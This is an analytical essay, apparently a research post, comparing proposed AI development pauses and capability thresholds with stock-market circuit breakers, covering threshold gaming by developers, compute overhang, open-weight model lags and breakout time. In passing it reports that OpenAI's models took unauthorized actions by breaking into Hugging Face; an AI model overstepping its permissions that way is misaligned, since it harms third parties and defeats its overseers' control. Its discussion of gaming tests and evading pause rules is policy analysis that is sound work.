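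Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded instead that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently, without access to the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's broader estimate as a rough doubling of progress, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. A threshold of 2 lies well inside that range, so an honest assessor could have concluded either that Anthropic had crossed it or that it had not.

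On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, which the policy allows. A day earlier it had written that its newest model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true. But Anthropic's conditional promises to delay development depend on whether it has, or is close to having, a "highly capable" model. It therefore matters which future models the company meant and how soon it expects them, and the filing includes neither detail.

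A company determined to avoid the threshold could have waited for clearer data. But Anthropic's declaration did not automatically trigger a pause, and the company made it in a prospectus, where leaving out a known risk can lead to lawsuits. The declaration fits Karnofsky's argument that companies report more honestly when the consequences are milder, though the threat of lawsuits could explain it equally well.

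The figure of 1.97 also happens to match the result of the Opus 4.5 biology trial. As with price moves, a cluster of results just below the trigger would suggest avoidance, but two results are too few to show a cluster, and METR calculated one of them. If companies published every result, including those well above and below the trigger, researchers could check whether results cluster there.

### Leaving hacking out

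A company can also avoid crossing a threshold by not setting one. Before February 2026, Anthropic said in its policy that AI-assisted hacking could pose serious risks but that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. It removed the subject in version 3.0 without deciding on a threshold or safeguards.

The omission made a practical difference six weeks later, in April 2026, when evaluators tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed it as High, the level that requires safeguards before release, and added safeguards and a program of restricted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues judge that it met OpenAI's definition of High, yet it triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy.

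Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability, as the research group Epoch AI recounted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). But it did so at its own discretion, and it had made no prior commitment that outsiders could hold it to.

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason for the removal, and suggest that the company may have come to see hacking as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological risks and added a category for sabotage by AI models, which supports this explanation. Together, the changes look more like a general reordering of priorities than an attempt to avoid one awkward result. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, understands the argument but thinks that in practice Anthropic has to deal with the risk, and finds it odd that the August report still leaves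 hacking out of its core threats.

The best evidence would be Anthropic's internal forecasts from early 2026. If staff already expected the next model to be exceptionally good at hacking, the timing would be harder to excuse. If the company had decided on the change long before seeing such results, the six-week gap would probably be a coincidence.

### Easing a safeguard before it applies

Anthropic's February rewrite also changed what higher thresholds would require. It turned protection against state-backed theft into a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund explain that this protection was RAND's Security Level 4.

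Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and no plausible way to have such strong protection ready by then without a pause or something close to one. The company therefore removed the requirement before it could hold up development, and that timing looks suspicious at first. Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse message, that companies drop their commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

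Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the missing safeguards for its higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. An open retreat is at least easier for outsiders to see and criticize than a weak definition with an impressive name.

The retreat was necessary only if Anthropic could not have met the old standard in time. RAND's pessimistic judgment was about Security Level 5, the strongest protection, so it does not settle the question for Level 4. An independent estimate of the cost and time needed for Level 4 would help show whether Anthropic could not meet the requirement or preferred not to pay for it.

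Even a standard already in force can be unclear. Karnofsky described two interpretations of the security standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025. Some people thought it was meant to stop even technically skilled employees with authorized access from stealing a model, while others thought such employees were outside its scope. Karnofsky considered the first goal unrealistic in the time available, and thought Anthropic probably met the second even without some of the measures it had added. If a standard can be read in two ways, a company can meet the weaker version while the public assumes it has met the stronger one.

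### Clauses that depend on rivals

A clause that lets a developer loosen its safeguards when a careless rival moves ahead adds a second judgment that outsiders cannot easily check. Besides deciding whether its own model is dangerous, the developer has to judge what its rival has built and how well the rival protects it. Karnofsky admitted that Anthropic finds it very hard to know how good competitors' safeguards are and, to a significant extent, even what their models can do.

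The case for these clauses is that withholding a model may protect hardly anyone if a rival already sells one that gives attackers the same help. But Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could weaken standards together. Suppose each company will release a model only if it is no more than 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Each increase looks small, but eight successive releases that use the full allowance would more than double the risk without any company breaking its rule.

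A company using the clause honestly should be able to show a regulator or auditor which rival it means and what evidence it has. It should tighten its safeguards again if the rival improves. In its original outline for these policies, METR asked for more, including that a company invoking such a clause tell its employees, board and government that its development was no longer safe. A company that only wanted an excuse would have little reason to say that.

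### Staying under a compute threshold

Compute thresholds are the AI triggers most like a price limit, because they are exact and everyone knows them in advance. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, applies to models above 10²⁶ operations. Both laws impose duties above their thresholds, but neither requires a pause. A law that did would give developers a stronger incentive to stay below the threshold.

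Developers can estimate in advance how much computation a training run will use. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and exceed the threshold. A developer who chose the smaller run to stay under the threshold would be acting like the investor who buys 39,000 shares instead of 50,000 to avoid triggering a halt.

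Stopping at 15 trillion tokens is gaming only if the risk stays the same. If the shorter run produces a less dangerous model, the rule has worked. But a developer could compensate for the shorter run, for example by training the model on answers from a larger one, and so reduce the measured computation without reducing the risk. Better algorithms also weaken the link between computation and risk. If they halve the computation needed for the same performance every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, a model just under the threshold can soon match an older one that was well over it.

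Developers also limit training runs to save money or because they have run out of good data, so a single run just below the threshold doesn't show that the developer was avoiding it. Stronger evidence would be many runs ending just below a legal threshold, only after the law was announced, with no similar pattern at other round numbers. Planning documents in which a developer gives the threshold as the reason for a run's size would be stronger still.

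### Safeguards without proof of a crossing

Developers have often applied safeguards before anyone proved that a model had crossed a threshold, so they do not always exploit ambiguity. Anthropic did this as a precaution in May 2025. OpenAI likewise said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its High threshold for biology, but treated the model as if it had, and later did the same with GPT-5.5.

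These decisions count against the idea that companies routinely declare whatever is most convenient. But both companies could go on developing and selling their models, and Anthropic says it put its safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky's account, by contrast, concerns thresholds that would have forced a pause. A company that is cautious when a doubtful result means adding filters might well look for reasons to dispute the same result if it meant stopping work for a year.

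OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra is a harder test. Even allowing for the Hugging Face break-in, the pause shows that a developer will sometimes accept a real delay without waiting for proof.

The drawback of precautionary safeguards is that a company can add them without declaring that its model has crossed the threshold, so an industry-wide trigger that depends on that declaration would not activate.

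### Common thresholds that outsiders can check

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for every company, with a shared measurement method so that an auditor could check the result. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

For deliberate misuse, they start from expected harm:

attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The extra harm from AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. For example, 1,000 attempts that each have a 2% chance of causing $1 million of damage produce an expected harm of $20 million. If AI increases the number of attempts to 1,200 and the chance of success to 3%, expected harm rises to $36 million, so AI adds $16 million.

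For hacking, the calculation leads to a simple test. A model crosses the minimum threshold if it completes the 32-step network attack even once within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have crossed it in April, and both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards. The dollar estimates behind the test are much less reliable than the test itself. Anterola and colleagues start from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion) and use their own rough guesses for how much different release restrictions would reduce the harm.

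Anterola and colleagues describe what a future threshold for biology would need, but concede that they have too little evidence to set one now. There have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks, so researchers have no record against which to check their estimates. No existing test covers the whole process, can still distinguish between the best models, and has the backing of the wider research community. The remedy is therefore unavailable for biology, where Anthropic first described the zone of ambiguity.

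They propose setting the threshold for AI research at five times the normal pace of progress, sustained for at least three months. They chose it to fit the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The doubling of pace in Anthropic's policy, sustained for a year, adds 12 months of progress. Five times the normal pace adds four months of progress every month, so it reaches the same total after three months.

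The two are not always equally strict. A year at four times the normal pace would produce 36 extra months of progress without crossing the proposed threshold. Anthropic declared its own threshold met when estimates of the speed-up were around 2. A law based only on the common minimum could therefore remain untriggered long after the strictest company had declared its own threshold met.

A company can also game the calculation by delaying a release, because the calculation divides the gain in a model's benchmark score by the time since an earlier model. By this measure, Mythos Preview had improved at 2.66 times Anthropic's earlier pace, well below the limit. If a later model gained 30 points in 120 days, it would be improving at 5.6 times that pace, which is over the limit. Delaying its release by 20 days would lower the figure to 4.8 and bring the model under the limit, even though employees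 may have been using it all along. Anterola and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest that auditors may need to see when a model became available inside the company.

Such audits depend on tests that keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

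They also depend on access and on what auditors may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the existence of redactions. That protects against a company suppressing an unwelcome verdict, but other researchers still cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

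## What an AI pause could displace or store up

Even if nobody games the threshold and every developer the rule covers stops, the pause could still fail in the two ways that critics of trading halts warn about. Progress might only be delayed, then arrive all at once when the pause ends, as price swings sometimes do after a halt. Or it might move to developers the rule doesn't cover, as trading moves to a market that stays open.

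Delay is worth more in AI than in markets, though. Postponing a share's fall to $85 by a day usually achieves little, but if a dangerous ability arrives a year late, developers and governments have had another year to prepare. The objection that a pause only postpones the problem is therefore weaker for AI than for trading halts, as long as people use the time and the restart doesn't make things worse.

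### The jump after a pause

People who fear a bad restart after a pause call the problem overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines it as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if the rules let them, especially by using more computing power for training. A pause could create an overhang by stopping training while factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. *Pause For Thought*, an essay from 2023, describes the worry that a six-month pause might slightly slow the search for better algorithms but wouldn't slow the improvement of chips at all.

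Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If that growth continues through a pause of m months, the computing power sold per quarter will be 2^(m/9) times as large at the end of the pause as at the start.

| Length of pause | Quarterly chip sales afterwards, compared with before |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times |
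| 12 months | 2.5 times |
| 24 months | 6.3 times |
| 36 months | 16 times |

Developers train on all their chips, including those bought in earlier quarters. But if sales have always grown at this rate, the total grows at the same rate. Suppose the industry sells 100 units of computing power in the last quarter before a pause, bringing the total to about 485. The next two quarters add 126 and 159, which raises the total to about 770, again 1.6 times as much. The largest training runs also benefit from having many chips in one place, and Epoch AI found that the record size for a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest site would be 1.8 times as large after six months.

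These calculations assume that recent growth continues. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only 2.5-fold a year since, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these may reflect a lull between chip generations. A commenter on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined much faster growth, with three new generations of Nvidia chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's trend gives only a 16-fold increase over three years, even though it includes growth in spending as well as better chips.

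Developers would have had this extra computing power without a pause, and would have been using it all along. The pause combines two quarterly steps of 26% into a single step of 59%. Someone who looked only at the months after a pause would see unusually fast progress and might decide that the pause had backfired, even if AI was still less advanced than it would have been without one. Studies of the days after a price limit is hit can mislead in the same way.

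A single large jump in AI capabilities can still be more dangerous than several small ones. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that sudden improvements leave people less time to evaluate what an AI is doing, work out how to improve it and intervene. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* adds that people would see the jump coming and might keep extending the pause to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump larger. Trading halts avoid this problem because they end at a set time.

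### Why the jump might be smaller

According to AI Impacts, a pause leads to rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly or developers evade it, and only if progress can catch up with where it would have been. There are reasons to doubt both conditions.

A long pause would probably reduce investment in chips. A company that had to stop its capabilities research, which takes up most of the computing power in Larsen and Dean's breakdown, would have little reason to buy more chips until it found another use for the ones it had. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also reports that capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they may need outside lenders, who might be reluctant to finance idle equipment. A six-month pause would have much less effect, because companies would still receive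 the chips they had ordered and would want to be ready for the restart.

Governments could also limit chips directly, or keep a cap on the largest training runs and raise it slowly. Suppose the cap stays fixed during a six-month pause, then rises by 40% a quarter while the supply of chips grows by 26%. After the pause, the largest permitted run would take about 13 months to return to its old trend, instead of jumping there at once. Carlsmith suggests that limits on computing power could tighten over time to offset better algorithms.

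But a restart can be gradual only if the government stays in control of it. In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky warned that a partial pause could instead end because developers found a way to scale up that the law didn't cover, officials accepted safeguards that looked good but were inadequate, or people decided that the pause's advocates had raised a false alarm. If the rules had banned only large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, Karnofsky thought progress after the pause could be extraordinarily fast.

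Even with plenty of chips, developers could not immediately recover the experiments they missed during a pause. They learn by training models and seeing what goes wrong, and they use each model to help build the next. The estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months gives a rough idea of the loss. Over six months without a pause, better algorithms and more chips would together multiply developers' effective computing power by 2.7. If a six-month pause halved the speed of algorithmic progress, the multiple would be 2.1, leaving developers with about 77% of the effective computing power they would otherwise have had.

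*Against “argument from overhang risk”* replies more generally that the delay is the direct effect of a pause and the rebound is a side effect, so we should want good evidence before assuming that the rebound matters more. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023) looked for precedents and found none. This is only mildly reassuring, since few technologies have depended on something whose supply was doubling every nine months.

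Overhang is therefore a serious objection to a pause that lasts several years, does not restrict chips, and ends abruptly, but a weak objection to a pause of a few months.

### How far behind are the developers a pause would miss?

A US pause would not bind Chinese developers, and no government can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Researchers and chip use could also move to countries without a pause. The new US rule on Chinese companies' access to overseas data centers gives a small example of such a shift in reverse. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to reports that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly rent for one leading Nvidia chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. If American developers paused, their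 rivals might find chips easier to rent, unless export rules stopped them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Epoch AI regularly measure how far behind these developers are. UK AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July, and Epoch AI lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*.

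| What they compared with the leading models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, spring 2026 (CAISI) | 8 months |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open-weight models' hacking ability, mid-2026 (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
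| Open-weight models' hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of the lag depend heavily on the tests used. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose, but eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which are secret. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 sets of tests, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 on private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to do well on a public test. Epoch AI also points out that leading companies don't always release their best models, so the true lag is probably longer than most of these figures.

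In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the US had lost its lead. However, government testers found that Kimi K3 was well behind the best US models at hacking. It completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

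But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and a single success is enough to cross the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose. If the computing budget for that threshold matched the one in this test, Kimi K3 crossed it only about three months after Mythos Preview. A developer can be far behind on average and still reach a particular trigger soon after the leader.

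A developer can also cause harm without catching up. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

### How long a partial pause could last

If developers outside the pause keep their present speed, a seven-month lead lasts for seven months of pausing. Most of the leads in the table are between four and eight months. If the other developers slowed to half their present speed, those leads would last between eight and 16 months.

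Recent US measures may be slowing Chinese developers that much. People familiar with the companies told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but may not until 2027. Part of the reason is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the limits on computing power and distillation.

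These forecasts come mostly from anonymous sources. The companies are also adapting. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size.

Distillation also means that a pause by the leaders would slow their followers somewhat, because followers could keep learning from the leaders' existing models but would have no stronger ones to copy. Catching up might then take about as long as the measured lag, and overtaking would take longer. Carlsmith's figure of a little over two years for a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power gives an idea of the slower pace, because it assumes progress from better algorithms alone. A rival with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. Chinese developers are much closer to the leaders than these figures imply, despite having far fewer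 chips, probably in part because they can copy.

According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which disputes much of Leicht's case, Leicht argues that politicians would most likely pass a unilateral pause without measures such as export controls, and that this would be worse than no pause. The measured lags support part of the argument. A year-long American pause without chip controls would probably use up the whole public lead, but a pause of two or three months probably would not. American companies could then use their stored-up chips to regain a lost lead, but that would mean making the jump that critics of a pause fear.

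### Setting the threshold by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would set the permitted level of AI low enough that a skilled, well-funded team breaking the rules would need at least two to three years to reach a dangerous level. The proposal takes this idea of "breakout time" from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. It defines AI as dangerous if the AI can improve itself without human help or if people could use it to carry out biological attacks.

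The permitted level could also fall during the pause. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, for example, the authority in charge might order developers to delete their strongest permitted model.

A harmless model can still be too close to danger, because developers use it to build its successor. Suppose models become dangerous at 100 on some scale of ability, and going from 60 to 80 takes a year. The table compares progress at a constant speed with progress at a speed proportional to the level already reached.

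| Permitted level | Time to reach 100 at constant speed | Time to reach 100 when progress feeds on itself |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 months | 21 months |
| 80 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 90 | 6 months | 4 months |

If inspectors need ten months to find and stop a violator, a limit of 80 is safe when progress is steady but too high when each advance speeds up the next. Accelerating progress also makes mistakes matter more. If a regulator sets the limit at 80 but misjudges the scale, so that the best permitted models are really at 90, the regulator has four months to react instead of nine. Capability tests are uncertain enough that a mistake of that size is easy to imagine.

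The proposal's own assumptions make a breakout time of two to three years hard to achieve. It assumes that AI is one to two years from fully improving itself at the current pace, and that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leaders. It would delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models of the time, but a violator could still start from the open-weight models, which anyone can copy. The longest breakout time that deletion alone could provide is therefore 18 to 32 months. Two years is near the middle of that range, so it is possible but far from assured, and three years is out of reach.

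Even that range overstates the time needed, because the people who built the deleted models would remember how and could work faster the second time. The one-to-two-year estimate also covers only self-improvement. Nobody can calculate a breakout time for biology, because researchers can't yet say what level of capability is dangerous there.

The author wants such a long breakout time because the estimate could be badly wrong, and an apparent three years might really be one. With the same margin of error, 25 months, the middle of the range, might really be about eight.

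Limits on chips would have to halve a violator's speed to stretch 18 months to three years. The proposal includes such limits. According to the proposal, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it makes only about 60 a year. That helps to control future chips, but a large stock already exists and nobody monitors it well. Carlsmith adds that secret work on algorithms is much harder to detect than a data center. Even so, Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, though probably not for decades.

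### What a restart cannot undo

Markets usually recover from a bad restart by themselves. The extra volatility after halts on NASDAQ and the New York Stock Exchange faded within hours. If a price overshoots when trading resumes, traders can push it back.

A model's ability doesn't return to its earlier level in this way. UK AISI notes that once a developer releases a model's weights, the developer can never again monitor how people use the model, fix its safeguards or withdraw it. A developer can delete a model it has kept private, but its staff keep what they learned by building it. A regulator that ended a pause too early could order another, but the second pause would start from the level of ability that models had reached by then, with less time left before they reached the dangerous level.

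## Design choices that change how people respond to a trigger

Developers can't unlearn what they learn from a badly timed restart, so most of the work of making a pause safe has to happen when people write the rule. Exchanges have changed almost every part of their trading halts since 1988. Their experience is most useful for deciding whom a pause should cover and how long it should last, and least useful for deciding where to set the trigger.

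### How far away to set the trigger

Chen's advice to set limits relative to a market's normal volatility is mainly a warning against tight limits. Chen told Vereckey that a tight limit meant to calm a volatile market is likely to backfire, because prices would often be close enough to the limit for the magnet effect to begin.

We can compare two markets on this basis by dividing each trigger by the market's usual daily move. The US figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges and advisers from trading firms wrote after the halts of March 2020. The Chinese figure is an estimate based on the CSI 300, which spent about 3% of its trading minutes in 2015 at least 5% away from the previous close. If moves from the previous close were normally distributed, their average size was about 1.8%.

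| Market and period | Usual daily move | First trigger | Trigger as a multiple of the usual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2015 | About 1.8% | 5% | 2.7 |
| United States, first three weeks of February 2020 | 0.7% | 7% | 10 |
| United States, 2–6 March 2020 | 3.3% | 7% | 2.1 |

By this measure, China's trigger was almost four times as tight as the US one in normal conditions. The true gap was probably smaller. Very large moves are more common than a normal distribution implies, so the usual Chinese move may have been below 1.8%. The year 2015 was also unusually turbulent.

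The last row shows that a fixed percentage limit becomes tighter relative to the market's usual moves when volatility rises. By that measure, the US market in the week before its first halt of 2020 was as close to its trigger as China's had been. An exchange could widen the limit as volatility rises, but a limit of ten times the usual move would have been 33% that week, larger than any one-day crash on record.

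A limit can also be too wide to trigger. In the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, just short of the 10% trigger then in force. David Rabinowitz of the bank UBS said in The Trade's *Higher threshold is key to circuit breaker success, say experts* that Chinese authorities worried about making their control too wide.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulated this trade-off with 1,000 computer traders and a burst of mistaken sell orders. The circuit breaker compared the current price with the price 10,000 orders earlier, and the mistaken orders pushed the price down by about 5% over that span. With a 1% trigger, the total fall was about 3%. A 10% trigger never tripped, and the price fell by about 20%. So a trigger has to be larger than ordinary moves over its time window but smaller than the moves it is meant to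 stop.

The simulation leaves out the magnet effect, the main argument against a tight limit, because its traders follow fixed formulas that don't account for an approaching halt. This makes tight limits look better than they are.

For AI, the closest equivalent of a daily price move is the usual gain from one model to the next. If each new model scores about 5 points higher on a test, a trigger set 5 points above today's best model is one ordinary release away, and every developer can anticipate it. A trigger set 30 points above gives developers much less reason to prepare for a pause.

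But Chen's advice transfers poorly to AI because capabilities, unlike prices, mostly go up. A price may never reach a wide limit, but a wide capability threshold mainly delays the stop until models are more dangerous. The threshold has to be set where the danger is, and if models are only one release away from that point, a tight trigger is unavoidable.

### The gap between limits

According to the MWCB Working Group, the industry concluded after the October 1997 halts that three features might have added to the selling once trading resumed: the limits were low, they were close together, and the second one closed the market for the day. An analyst quoted in Gulf Times' *China circuit breaker slammed for stoking volatility* made a similar complaint about the small gap between China's limits.

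When the second limit is close to the first, traders have a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumes, because another halt could easily lock them in. Suppose price moves over the rest of the day have a standard deviation of 3%. Under the random-walk formula, the chance of reaching the second limit is about 50% if it is 2 points lower and about 5% if it is 6 points lower.

What happens at the second limit also matters. The US rule leaves 13 percentage points between the first halt and closure for the day, compared with 2 in China.

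The MWCB Working Group found no sign that the US limits attract prices. On the four days of halts in March 2020, the index fell to lows of between 8% and 12.2%, never reaching the second trigger at 13%. The group used this to reject a 2016 proposal by an official advisory subcommittee to raise the first trigger to 10%. Four days are too few to settle the question, and the exchanges were judging their own rule, but the result is consistent with the idea that a wide gap between triggers is safer.

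An AI rule could likewise require safeguards at a lower threshold and a pause at a higher one, as OpenAI's High and Critical levels roughly do. The gap between them should be long enough to build the safeguards. If models reach the second threshold four months after the first, but the safeguards take nine months to build, a developer that crosses the first threshold can expect a pause four months later. This argument for a wide gap doesn't depend on the market evidence, which is thin.

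### Fixed rules or official judgment

An exchange could weaken the magnet effect by letting officials decide when to stop trading, because people can't rush to beat a halt they can't predict. *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (Subrahmanyam, 1995) gives another argument for discretion, that officials can consider factors besides the size of the price move, such as how easily people can still trade.

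That summary comes from *Trading Halts or Price Limits* (Kim, Yagüe and Yang, 2003), which tested the idea in Spain. The Spanish regulator could halt trading in any share at its discretion, while a daily price limit, usually 15%, applied automatically. Volatility stayed the same after halts but rose after shares hit their price limits. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed after halts and widened after shares hit the lower limit.

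Trading may have been calmer after halts than after limit hits because investors had learned something, not because an official had chosen the moment. The regulator usually announced why it had halted a share, while investors often had no explanation for a limit hit. The halted companies were also larger and more actively traded. In an older laboratory experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, prices instead adjusted better under limits than under halts, and best with neither.

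Discretion also leaves room for favoritism. *Why can't I trade?* (Marshall, Rogers and Zechman, 2018) examines discretionary halts in single stocks from 2012 to 2015. Exchanges were less likely to halt trading for good news than for bad, and less likely to halt trading in companies whose chief executives traded opportunistically. The halts that were hardest to explain by ordinary factors were less effective, with smaller price changes during the halt and larger reversals afterwards. These are correlations, but they suggest that exchanges sometimes served the interests of the companies they list.

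Favoritism would do more damage in AI than in stock trading, because an official who chooses which of a few leading developers to stop may decide who leads the industry. An exchange that wrongly spares one stock affects only one of thousands. A company that receives an order like the US government's withdrawal order of June 2026 can't easily tell whether its rivals are being treated the same way.

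Making pauses unpredictable wouldn't remove the incentive to race either, because a developer who thinks an official might call one in any month still has some reason to hurry. The benefit is that hurrying no longer brings the pause closer, unless officials are watching how fast the developer is moving.

One compromise is to publish the threshold and its consequences but keep the dates of some tests secret. Developers would then know what they must not do, but not when a model needs to look harmless. Officials could also have the power to stop work early, but not to excuse a company that has crossed the threshold. Nobody has tried either idea on a mandatory AI pause, so the case for both is theoretical.

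### More than one sign of danger

Chen told Vereckey that basing a circuit breaker on price alone is "probably not a great idea". He wants regulators to look for direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looked for such evidence after the 1997 halts and found little sign that buyers had become scarce enough to justify stopping the whole market.

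*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering a halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a preset level. In its model, this change reduces the extra volatility that a price trigger causes, though no market has tested the result.

Like a large price fall, a high score on a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities may or may not mean that something has gone wrong. The AI equivalent of a broken market is a failure of safeguards. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is much less dangerous if its filters work and nobody can steal it. A second sign might therefore be how often outside testers get past the filters, or whether the model has taken unauthorized actions, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

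Whoever writes a pause rule with two warning signs has to decide whether one is enough to trigger it. Suppose each sign catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and the two signs' errors are independent.

| A pause requires | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both signs | 81% | 1% |
| Either sign | 99% | 19% |

Chen is concerned about unnecessary halts, which favors requiring both signs before a halt. That makes sense in a market that would probably have coped without the halt, but less sense when a missed warning could lead to irreversible harm. Requiring both signs also makes the rule easier to game, because a developer only has to avoid triggering one of them. For AI, it is probably better to use a second sign to catch models that the first one misses.

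### A safety margin for an uncertain test

Even a good test of dangerous ability has some error. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 70, and test results vary around the true score with a standard deviation of 5 points. A regulator who sets the trigger at 70 will miss half of the models whose true score is exactly 70. A lower trigger catches more of them but also stops models well below the danger level.

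| Trigger | Chance of stopping a model with a true score of 70 | Chance of stopping a model with a true score of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 65 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 97.7% | 15.9% |

False stops can outnumber correct ones because most models are not dangerous. If a regulator tests 20 models, one with a true score of 70 and 19 with a true score of 55, a trigger of 60 will stop the dangerous one almost every time, along with about three of the others. Roughly three out of four pauses will be unnecessary.

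This gives careful developers, as well as reckless ones, a reason to game the test. Suppose a pause would cost a developer 100 and its model's true score is 55. The developer's expected loss is 0.1 if the trigger is 70, but 15.9 if the trigger is 60. With the lower trigger, it would be worth spending almost 15.9 to get a lower score. Its employees could do this with a clear conscience, because they would be right that the model is safe.

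Developers of dangerous models can use the same tricks. If gaming lowers every result by 10 points, a model with a true score of 70 will average 60, and a trigger of 60 will catch it only half the time. Despite its 10-point margin, that trigger would provide no more protection than a trigger of 70 with honest tests.

A regulator can reduce this pressure by measuring more accurately. The average of four tests with unrelated errors has a standard deviation of 2.5 points instead of 5. A trigger of 65 then catches the dangerous model 97.7% of the time and almost never stops the one at 55. But repeating a test doesn't help if every version fails to measure the same ability.

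A score of 60 could also lead to a longer test under outside supervision, with a pause only if that test confirms the danger. After a false alarm, a developer would then face days or weeks of extra testing instead of a long pause. This kind of margin covers only measurement errors, so a regulator who also wants time to catch a violator would need to add the margin for breakout time.

The percentages follow from the assumptions, but nobody knows how much gaming a given margin would provoke.

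### Who has to stop

US exchanges coordinate their halts because people who can't sell shares will sell futures instead. Keeping the rules aligned takes constant work. In March 2020, the overnight limit on S&P 500 futures was 5%, while the first trigger for shares was 7%. On three of the four days with market-wide halts, futures hit their limit before the stock market opened, so traders lost their best guide to prices. The futures exchange has since widened its overnight limit to 7%.

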